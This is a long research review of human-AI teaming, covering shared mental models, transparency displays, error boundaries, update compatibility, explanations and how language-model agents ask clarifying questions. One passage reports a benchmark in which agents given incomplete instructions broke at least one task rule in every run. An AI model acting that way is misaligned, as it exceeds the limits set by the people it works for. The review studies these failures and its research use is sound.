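In many studies of human-AI teams, a person plays the AI. Researchers do this because building a capable agent is expensive and because using a person lets them study people's expectations separately from the machine's abilities. Before testing their program, Cooke and colleagues ran 20 three-person, all-human crews. In half the crews, they told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was a program, and in the other half that the pilot was a person at another location.

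The belief made no difference to team performance, with average scores of 256 for the supposed program and 259 for the remote human. Crews who thought their pilot was a program liked it more and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a wish to control the automation. But the overall difference was not significant (p = .45), and the pattern across missions was significant only at a lenient 10 percent threshold. When asked afterwards, 90 percent of those with a supposed program said they had suspected a human, although the question was rather leading.

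This experiment also used Pathfinder, the program that Lim and Klein used, to compare members' mental models. Neither similarity nor accuracy differed between the two groups. But with ten crews in each group, a difference had to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The researchers also measured knowledge in the main experiment but did not give the results in their 2016 report, so readers cannot tell from it whether crews with the real program had less similar models or just talked less.

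*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* used the same deception with some of its 46 all-human teams, and interviewed them afterwards. Such studies show what people expect of a machine. Good performance by these teams is not evidence that a real agent could do the job, because a person in the machine's role still understands sentences, notices trouble and can guess what a colleague wants.

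In a later drone experiment, a trained experimenter imitated the program's limited way of communicating. The crews flew ten missions, during which displays failed, the pilot behaved wrongly and, at the end, an attacker took over part of the system. With practice, crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they handled the attack badly. One possible reason is that crew members can discuss a faulty display with the pilot, whereas a faulty pilot is an unreliable source of information about the problem.

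### Giving the machine a model of its partner

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tested a training method from human teams on pairs made up of a person and a robot. The 36 participants taught a robot to work with them on a task in which one partner places screws and the other drills them in. In the cross-training group, the partners sometimes swapped roles. When they kept their own roles, the robot estimated what the person would do next. When they swapped, it learned what the person wanted from it by watching the person do its job. In the comparison group, participants instead told the robot whether each of its actions was good or bad.

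After cross-training, the person and robot spent 71 percent more time working simultaneously, and the person spent 41 percent less time idle. Participants also trusted the robot more. Cross-training therefore helped, but perhaps for a different reason than in human crews. A demonstration gives a learning robot much more information than a rating does, so the improvement may have come mainly from teaching the robot better. The experiment does not establish how much people gained from seeing the task from the robot's side.

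Gervits and colleagues built robots that shared knowledge with each other. In a virtual spacecraft orbiting Mars, each of 36 participants had to mark landmarks on a map as a rover reported them. Meanwhile, some of the 72 fuel tubes on board became damaged. The participant had to find a damaged tube, switch it off and have one of two robots repair it, because only robots could enter the radioactive corridors. The robots could also patrol and make repairs on their own, and they obeyed spoken instructions.

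In one condition, the two robots shared a store of knowledge about the tubes, their own actions and the team. In the other, each robot had its own store, and the robots could not talk to each other. Teams whose robots shared their knowledge performed significantly better. Gervits and colleagues call this the first demonstration that shared mental models can improve the performance of a team that includes fully autonomous robots interacting in natural language.

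But only the robots shared this model. Two robots with one store of knowledge can avoid duplicating work, just as two repair vans can when one dispatcher directs them. This helps the person who works with the robots, but it is closer to good engineering than to what Cannon-Bowers and Salas had noticed in expert crews.

Experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology address the human side more directly. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, varied how correct the partners' models of the task were and how complete their models of each other were. Partners who shared models decided faster and more accurately. When only one partner had a model of the other, the effects on performance were mixed. Performance improved when the person understood the AI system and the system had a model of the person.

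The National Academies left open whether it helps for an AI system to be aware of the person. In Walsh's experiments it did, provided that the person also understood the system. The system could also infer a user's tendencies, abilities and preferences from their decisions, so a designer would not have to enter them by hand. But in these decision tasks, one person and one agent did much the same work and depended on each other far less than the members of a drone crew do.

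*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) extended this work to a person who supervises two agents. After a storm, the supervisor must decide where in a city to deliver food and where to put a generator. One agent recommends a place for the food and the other a place for the generator. The supervisor does not see the original data on flooding and closed areas, so each agent also combines the data into a summary map.

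Narayanan and Feigh had the agents process the data in the same way for some groups, so their summary maps matched, while for others the maps conflicted. They also gave some supervisors an explanation of how the agents could be inconsistent and how this affected the maps. Each agent's advice was right half the time, so even when the maps matched, both were wrong in six of the twelve tasks.

Supervisors who received the explanation made better decisions over time without slowing down, and accepted more of the agents' suggestions without becoming biased towards them. When the agents' suggestions conflicted, these supervisors judged the agents' relative competence more accurately and reported less effort. Supervisors without the explanation were more vigilant, which is sensible when agents are wrong half the time but tiring for someone who does not know what to look for.

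The "team model" here was a set of instructions, and the experiment shows that useful instructions about a machine's errors help people work with it. This is evidence that the person's model of the machine matters. The experiment does not test whether similarity between models matters, because the supervisor and the agents were supposed to know different things. Narayanan and Feigh's poster *Influence of Human-AI Team Structuring on Shared Mental Models* adds that, in such hierarchies, keeping track of each agent gets harder as the number of agents grows, and that partial awareness may leave members without the context they need.

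### Changing the number of agents

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) studied team cognition by comparing teams of three people, two people with one agent, and one person with two agents in NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency dispatch. Participants felt they shared less understanding with agents than with people, and they trusted agents less when no other human was on the team. The similarity of mental models was also less consistent in teams with agents. As in human teams, understanding developed gradually and communication helped, especially when members talked about actions and stated their goals explicitly.

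A feeling of shared understanding may have little effect on performance, though. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulation and added all-agent teams. The team cognition people perceived did not predict their team's performance. All-human teams performed worst, mixed teams better and all-agent teams best.

The ranking is better evidence about the task than about teamwork. If the agents are better dispatchers than the participants, every replacement will raise the score, even if coordination suffers. Such a comparison can reveal harm to coordination only if the agents and the people are about equally good at the job, or if researchers know how well each would do alone. In the drone experiment, the pilot's separate score served this purpose, and it showed that a program that flew well could still be a poor crewmate.

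### Seventy-six articles

The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* covers the experiments published up to about 2020. It includes only those in which the agent at least proposed an action and carried it out once a person approved. It excludes physical robots because a body may affect people in ways that a program on a screen does not.

All 76 articles reported simulations, and 57 of them involved military or emergency tasks. Text chat was the most common way to communicate, used alone in 39 articles, while only two relied on speech or other sound. Eighteen articles used the Arizona drone simulator, and another 15 used a simulator in which an agent manages a convoy of vehicles and suggests route changes, so these two simulators account for 43 percent of the articles. The review also counted articles separately if they analysed different variables from what appeared to be the same data, so the 18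 articles on drone crews represent fewer than 18 independent experiments.

The reviewers sorted the factors that researchers had varied into agent characteristics, team make-up, task, individual differences, training and communication. They found some consistent results, but most studies looked at only one step in the chain from these factors to performance. An experiment might show that training improves a team's score, or that it changes how members communicate, without testing whether the communication explains the score. Shared mental models are supposed to be an intermediate step in this chain, so most of these experiments could have produced the same results even if the theory were false.

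*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 human-computer interaction studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. Shared mental models, the division of roles and coordination are among the better-studied topics. Researchers have paid much less attention to how teams form and how they improve over long periods. The drone crews spent about seven hours together, including training, which is little time for a person to learn a colleague's habits or for a colleague's silence to become habitual.

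## Telling people what the machine is doing and when it errs

Designers can help people learn a machine's behavior faster by telling them what it is doing and which cases it gets wrong. This recommendation follows from both theories.

Telling people what a machine is doing and when it errs can improve their understanding of it, their reliance on it, or joint performance, and studies often measure only one of these. Suppose a program that advises an air traffic controller handles climbing aircraft badly. The controller understands the program better after learning this, and relies on it better by rejecting its bad advice about climbing aircraft while accepting its good advice about the rest. Joint performance is better if the controller and the program together keep aircraft apart more reliably than before, and ideally more reliably than either would alone. But a controller may know about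 the weakness and still follow the advice when busy, or may reject bad advice without having a better alternative.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known guide to what a display should contain. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Its model has three levels, based on Endsley's. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are.

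Army researchers built systems on this model, including a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its level 1 display showed where the robot was, where it was going and how much power it had left. Level 2 showed the main reason for its actions, such as saving time. Level 3 showed its expected arrival time and the resources it would use on the way.

Endsley's levels build on one another, because people cannot understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues' transparency levels need not, since an operator in a hurry may need to know only what the agent proposes and what will probably happen, without the reasons. The transparency levels also describe what is on the screen, whereas Endsley's describe what the operator knows. Experiments are needed to test whether displaying the information gives the operator that knowledge.

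Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more, because someone who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They sort decisions about advice into hits (accepting right advice), misses (rejecting right advice), false alarms (accepting wrong advice) and correct rejections (rejecting wrong advice). A transparent display should increase both hits and correct rejections, so more frequent agreement with the agent is not enough to show that the display worked. They also expect a higher workload, because the operator has more to read.

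### Trials with robots and unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with students who sent unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first plan and a second one. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, one showing level 1 information, one showing levels 1 and 2, and one showing all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so someone who always chose the first plan would have been right in five.

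In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, performance rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of this research, reports that participants were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels of transparency. This is good evidence of better reliance. But Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust, workload and usability, not situation awareness, so the experiment does not show that better awareness was the reason.

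Participants also trusted the agent more as transparency increased, even though it was wrong equally often with every display. The review suggests that when an agent shows its uncertainty, people may come to trust it to indicate when it might be wrong. That trust would be sensible, but a general trust rating cannot distinguish it from indiscriminate trust.

When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface, participants again performed best with the most information. But this time they took longer to respond, so the absence of a delay in the first experiment may have depended on the layout.

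The trial of the squad robot measured participants' awareness with SAGAT-style questions. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring the robot's display. They understood the robot's reasons better and predicted its future state better when the display included its projections. The effect on understanding was modest, at about 6 percent of the variance, and adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. Some of the improvement in prediction may be recall, since the fullest displays showed the robot's own forecasts. Participants could not intervene in the robot's actions, so the trial could not show whether they would have relied on it better.

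More detail can also do harm. RoboLeader, an agent that suggests route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, gave its operators either no reason for a change, a short reason such as dense fog ahead, or the same reason with the age of the information ("1 hour"). In a first experiment, operators knew little about the alternative route. Those given the short reason chose better routes and were less complacent, meaning less prone to follow the agent uncritically. Operators who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those given no reason. The researchers suspect that the time was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog could be a reason either to change route or to stay on it. In a second experiment, operators had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to hurt people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

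### Seventeen experiments

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments in safety-critical fields and found 17, the oldest from 2014. About half used Chen and colleagues' model, and none tested the model behind Coactive Design. The reviewers concluded that transparency generally helps, but the benefit depended on what people had to do.

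| The person's job | Experiments | General pattern with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an agent's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions, no extra workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when necessary | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, with little performance to measure |

Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a decline. In one, awareness improved on SAGAT but not on SART, in which operators rate their own awareness. Only two experiments found a higher workload, so there was little support for the fear that more information would overload people. In one of those two, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, perhaps because participants had more text to read.

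The most realistic experiments in the review come from Skraaning and Jamieson, whose nuclear crews also figured in the dispute over the lumberjack effect. In the first two experiments, licensed operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and reported a lower workload when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment. They rated their awareness higher when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but not when the feedback covered only what had failed.

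In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and two extra displays listed its past, current and planned actions. Operators with these displays were no more aware or successful than those without them, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Operators can thus learn more about the machine while losing track of what it is controlling, which is a serious problem with adding information as a remedy.

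Only five of the 17 experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, so most could not test whether better awareness explains better performance. Many also reported too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Twelve used non-expert participants, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their workload.

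### Right advice, wrong advice

A total score may not show whether people got better at accepting good advice or at rejecting bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) reported the two separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The 131 students in their study chose which of two unmanned vehicles should carry out each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time.

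For half the missions, participants saw only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw its calculations as bar graphs, with a symbol for every condition included in them. If the calculations left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. The table converts the published rates into decisions per 100 missions.

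| Decisions per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 75 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 25 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Right decisions in total | 82.5 | 86.5 |

Nearly all the gain came from accepting correct advice. Participants were hardly any better at catching the Recommender's mistakes, although the graphs showed the information needed to find them. They also decided about a second faster, which suggests that they did not spend much extra time checking.

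Transparency made people both better at telling right advice from wrong and more inclined to agree with the machine. If they had only become more inclined to agree, they would have accepted more wrong advice. Instead, they accepted more right advice and about as much wrong advice as before, because the two changes cancelled out when the advice was wrong. This is a clear improvement for a system whose errors do little harm, but it may be no improvement for one whose rare errors kill people.

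With high transparency, the pair did better than the Recommender alone, which would have scored 75 percent. The pair may also have done better than the participants alone, who were right about 83 percent of the time when they practised without advice. But that practice covered only 20 missions at the start, so the participants might have scored above 83 percent without advice by the end.

The National Academies list communicating an AI system's confidence among the research needs in this area, and Tatasciore and colleagues tested that too. For about half the participants, the Recommender's advice came with a label of "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Highly confident advice was right 90 percent of the time, and somewhat confident advice 60 percent. Participants used the labels, accepting more of the right advice when it was marked highly confident (91 percent against 87) but rejecting less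 of the wrong advice (64 percent against 74). These gains and losses balanced out, and the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The labels may have had little room to improve accuracy. Someone who accepted all the highly confident advice without checking it would have been right in 45 missions out of 50, and the participants were right in about 44 despite their checking. The labels could still have saved them effort if they had been willing to stop checking that advice.

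How much transparency helps also depends on how reliable the automation is. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the automation would be. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable automation but not from the more reliable automation, possibly because they saw less reason to examine it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues then tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. They expected it to help most when people had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. Participants without a recommendation did seem to study the information more closely, but the information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

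### When nobody wrote the errors

The Recommender made only mistakes that the researchers had programmed, such as overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect. A display could show its calculation, and a careful user could find the faulty step. A system that has learned from data may have no such step. Its developers did not program its errors, and *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that they have to test the system to discover what it has learned.

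A user can work well with an AI system without knowing how it reaches its answers, if they know which answers to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The user's mental model of the system is then a guess at where this boundary lies. Suppose a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. This boundary is simple, because a few words describe it, and consistent, because it has no exceptions. A doctor who knows the boundary can overrule the program in exactly the cases it gets wrong.

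To find out how people learn such boundaries, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted it gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if Marvin was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that computed the right answer but paid nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is wrong, accepting pays on average

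4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents,

so it is worth accepting only if Marvin is wrong less than 20 percent of the time on objects of that kind. Workers had no way of judging the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when to trust Marvin.

One worker's record shows how this happens. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money, the worker began to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on blue ones before learning to overrule those too. The worker later made another mistake on a red one, and only then began to overrule Marvin on every small circle. Most of this worker's mistakes came before about round 45, in a game with only three visible features and feedback after every decision.

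Workers scored higher when one description covered Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when two were needed (red squares or small circles). They scored lower when the objects had more features to track. But for a given number of features, workers did better when the description combined more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. If Marvin erred only on one kind of object, workers improved with practice, even when it sometimes got that kind right. They hardly improved when it was wrong on 85 percent of that kind and 15 percent of all the others, and only about half of them made the best choice. By the formula above, accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects then paid an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so these workers had less to gain from learning the boundary. They also had more trouble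 finding it.

The experiment had 25 workers in each condition, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which may have removed some honest people who never worked out the pattern. The button also simplified the task because it was never wrong. This meant that better reliance on Marvin always improved joint performance, whereas a doctor who overrules a program can be mistaken.

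### A better program and a worse pair

Users who have learned when a system errs can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the system changes. In an invented example, an AI errs on 10 of 100 cases. The user recognises this kind of error and corrects all ten, so the pair gets all 100 cases right. An updated version errs on only five cases, but the old version got these right and the errors are of a kind unfamiliar to the user. The user accepts the wrong advice on all five, and the pair gets only 95 right. The table also includes an update that corrects five of the old errors and makes no new ones, and a user who accepts all of the AI's advice.

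| Right answers, of 100 (invented) | Old version | Update with five new errors | Update with five of the old errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| AI with a user who knows the old errors | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| AI with a user who accepts everything | 90 | 95 | 95 |

The two updates are equally accurate, so a developer who tested only the AI would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Testing with newcomers would not help the developer choose, because they gain five cases from either update. An experienced user does worse after the first update but not after the second.

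Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

This is 85/90, or 94 percent, for the update with new errors and 90/90, or 100 percent, for the other. A short paper from the same project, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), argues that updates should stay compatible with what users have come to expect. In the full study, a more accurate but incompatible update could make the human-AI pair perform worse. Developers can train for compatibility by penalizing new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

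The loss in the example need not last. If the user learns to recognise the new kind of error, the pair returns to 100 and the user has only five cases to handle instead of ten. The user will learn this faster if the five cases have something in common that the user can see.

### Explanations and the better partner

Another way to help people judge a learned system is to have it explain each recommendation. A user who sees a bad reason can reject the advice without knowing about the system's errors in general. Bansal and other colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each might correct the other. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

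Earlier studies had found that explanations improved performance, but in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could do better just by agreeing with it more often. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong. They get four more decisions right and one more wrong, a net gain of three, without understanding the AI any better. Any other way of increasing agreement by the same amount would have worked as well.

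In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues had already mentioned two reasons why explanations might help less than expected. An explanation of how a system works may not show when it fails, and checking an explanation can take as long as solving the problem from scratch.

Researchers who say that AI "helps" people often mean that people do better with it than without it. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. If the person alone gets 70 cases right, the AI alone 90 and the two together 85, they pass the first test but fail the stricter one. Vaccaro and colleagues applied the stricter test in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the AI and to lose when the AI alone outperformed the person. *From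 Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes the same overall pattern as losses in judgement and decisions but gains in creating content and formulating problems.

People and AI may still be able to complement each other, because the average includes many tasks in which nobody had told users where the AI went wrong, and in which users may have made the same mistakes as the AI. A person choosing between two answers can also do little more than agree or disagree with the AI, while someone writing with an AI can keep one part of a draft and rework another. But the average does show that having a person check an AI's decisions doesn't guarantee better decisions.

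### Stronger models and rarer errors

Most of this evidence comes from AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, so it doesn't show how current systems perform. Tong's January 2026 review still describes the pattern, but it covers older experiments and cannot establish that the pattern holds for newer systems. If the relationship that Vaccaro and colleagues found does hold, stronger models should make the losses in decision tasks more common, because the AI will more often outperform the person. The person can then improve on the AI's decisions only by catching its remaining errors, and transparency helped least with that in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment.

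Those errors will also be harder to learn from experience. A user who sees 50 cases a day from an AI that errs on one in ten sees about five errors a day. If the AI errs on one in a thousand, the user sees about one error every 20 working days, and may not find out that it was an error. Seeing ten errors would take about 200 working days, and by then the developer may well have released an update that makes different errors.

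General-purpose models add a further difficulty because they can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Research on this is recent. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) examines how people respond to errors on easier and harder tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines how people revise their opinion of an AI and decide what to hand over to it. In July 2026, seven years after the experiments with Marvin, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

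Developers are in a better position than users to find rare errors, because they can test a system on many thousands of cases with known answers. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* proposes that developers give users short statements of how well the system does on particular kinds of cases. In its experiments, such descriptions could make people working with an AI more accurate, partly by helping them spot its failures and partly by leading them to rely on it more where it was good. Marvin's partners had to discover this kind of information for themselves, at a cost of 16 cents per mistake. The approach works only for errors that developers have found and can describe in terms users can recognise, and developers would have to recheck the descriptions after every update.

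## Shared understanding with agents built on language models

Marvin could only recommend an answer, and its partners could only accept or overrule it. An agent built on a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) can also ask what its partner meant, explain its plan and read the team's files. It may then work unsupervised for hours.

*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends Endsley's account of team situation awareness to agents built on language models by adding role specification (a clear division of tasks) and role fluidity (the freedom to change it). When roles are fluid, what each member needs to know changes during the work. The paper also treats shared situation awareness as a kind of shared mental model, which blurs a useful distinction between knowledge of the present and knowledge meant to last. Partners share the first mainly through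 conversation and store the second mainly in shared files, and these go wrong in different ways.

### Common ground

The theory of shared mental models was meant to explain how partners coordinate when they hardly talk, while the theory of common ground explains what they do when they talk. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise the standard account, which Clark and Brennan gave in 1991. Partners build common ground, the knowledge they believe they share, through a process called grounding. One partner presents something, and the other shows they have understood it, for example by acknowledging it or giving a relevant reply. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

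Suppose the controller from the earlier examples tells the pilot of jet A to stop climbing at 32,000 feet. If the pilot reads back "32,000", both know the height and each has evidence that the other knows it. If the pilot reads back "33,000", the controller can correct the mistake before it matters. The brigade commander who called his staff member wanted the same kind of evidence.

Partners also try to keep their combined effort low. A rough description followed by a question often takes less work than a perfect description. In experiments by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), pairs who repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figures agreed on ways to refer to them, and their descriptions became shorter. Saving effort this way works only if the listener speaks up when a description is unclear.

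### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and language models use clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. A clarification checks what the partner meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gives another emotional support, teaches them English or persuades them to donate. For each message this person wrote, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then classified the human and GPT-3.5 messages.

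| Share of messages | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 as supporter | Human teachers | GPT-3.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain such an act. The gap varied, and in the teacher role the model asked nearly as many follow-up questions as people did. When Shaikh and colleagues changed the prompt to reduce the gap, follow-up questions in the support conversations rose to 42 percent of messages, well above the human rate, but clarifications reached only about 1 percent. An assistant can therefore ask too many questions and still omit the ones that would prevent a misunderstanding. Shaikh and colleagues attributed part of the gap to preference training, in which developers adjust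 a model towards answers that people prefer.

These counts measure what a model writes, not what it or its partner understands. Nobody replied to the model's messages, so the experiment can't show whether the missing acts would have caused misunderstandings.

GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models from mid-2026 but did not compare them with people. They removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the rules on what the agent was allowed to do in 48 computer tasks. Each model worked in four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for information in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth. How often an agent asks therefore depends heavily on the harness.

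The agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions and in 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents asked would have raised the second figure to 36.6 percent. When the rules were missing, the agents finished the work as often as before but broke at least one rule each time, so none of these runs counted as a success. Answers to their questions would have raised the success rate only to 3.2 percent.

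An agent, like a new colleague, has little reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of. Someone who knows the rule has to mention it without being asked, which requires an accurate idea of what the agent does not know. Having the agent ask more questions therefore cannot fully replace the person's mental model of it.

Language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) offers a test of how well models elicit missing information and a way to train them to do it. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who have answered an assistant's questions may feel understood and so check its answer less carefully, even though it may still be wrong.

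### Solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues adapted a puzzle from research on human pairs to study whether partners come to understand each other, which counting questions does not show. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and has to tell a Worker how to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Four successive puzzles use the same four pieces, so a pair can save effort by agreeing on what to call them.

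Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 by text chat to complete puzzles, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper received pictures of the Worker's progress. These pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly than the other pairs, but neither group improved from one puzzle to the next.

In earlier studies, human pairs made up for a missing view by talking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 did not, and they asked for and made fewer corrections without the pictures than with them. When one participant asked whether a placement was right, the model answered that it could not see the participant's progress and went on to the next piece.

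People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. It kept repeating full descriptions where people said "the checkerboard", and some participants began to use the identification numbers it had introduced, such as "ID16".

Poelitz and colleagues did not test human pairs on the same screens, so text chat may explain some of the difference from earlier studies, many of which used speech. They stress that other models may behave differently. They say the pictures support situation awareness, but they varied what the Helper could see and did not test what the Helper knew. The correct puzzles are good evidence that a pair coordinated but weaker evidence about why.

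### What the new measures measure

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of human and machine actions. Recent measures differ in which of these they capture. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) searched conversations between pairs of people for mismatched beliefs. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected people's own accounts of their thinking and had language models predict them. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored simulated agents on how well they understood a task.

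| Study | Who worked together | What the researchers recorded | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues | 40 people, each with GPT-4.1 | Correct puzzles, questions and repairs | The match between partners, judged by what they did |
| Kowalyshyn and Scheutz | 20 pairs of people | Mismatched beliefs inferred from talk | The match between two people |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 pairs of people | Reports of their thinking, and models' predictions of these | A person's model, a machine's output and the match between them |
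| Lu and colleagues | 5 to 17 simulated agents | Ratings of how much messages helped | A machine's output |

Only the puzzle paired a person with an AI system. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used a video game in which the Spotter had the written descriptions of targets and the Photographer had the better binoculars. They sorted mismatches in the partners' beliefs into four types. In a contradiction, the partners hold opposite beliefs. A false belief conflicts with the known facts, an unsupported belief has nothing to confirm or refute it, and an omission is a belief that one partner holds and the other's model lacks. A language model found 1,447 mismatches across the twenty teams, most of them omissions.

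A team's average number of mismatches in the first three rounds correlated at .56 with its number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may show only that some teams always have more mismatches than others. They compared only two teams to connect mismatches with performance. The team with fewer mismatches scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5.

The method can also misinterpret silence, because it infers an omission when a member's role implies that they should know something but their talk does not reflect it. An expert crew of the kind that interested Cannon-Bowers and Salas may say little because both members already know what the other would tell them, and the method could treat their silence as an omission. The method also detects mostly current beliefs, goals and commitments, which are closer to situation awareness than to lasting mental models.

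In a study by Chen and colleagues, a Guide whose map showed a route used text chat to help a Follower draw it on a map without one. Participants reported their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards, they reviewed each of their actions, 2,987 in all, and chose from set answers about the team's goal, what their partner understood and why they had taken the action.

The researchers then gave language models the earlier actions and reports and had them predict the next report. The table gives the range for four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

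| What the models predicted | Right for Followers | Right for Guides | Most common answer, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the team's goal | 64–75% | 35–56% | 57% |
| View of the partner's understanding | 67–76% | 34–58% | 65% |
| Reason for own action | 52–60% | 23–32% | 42% |

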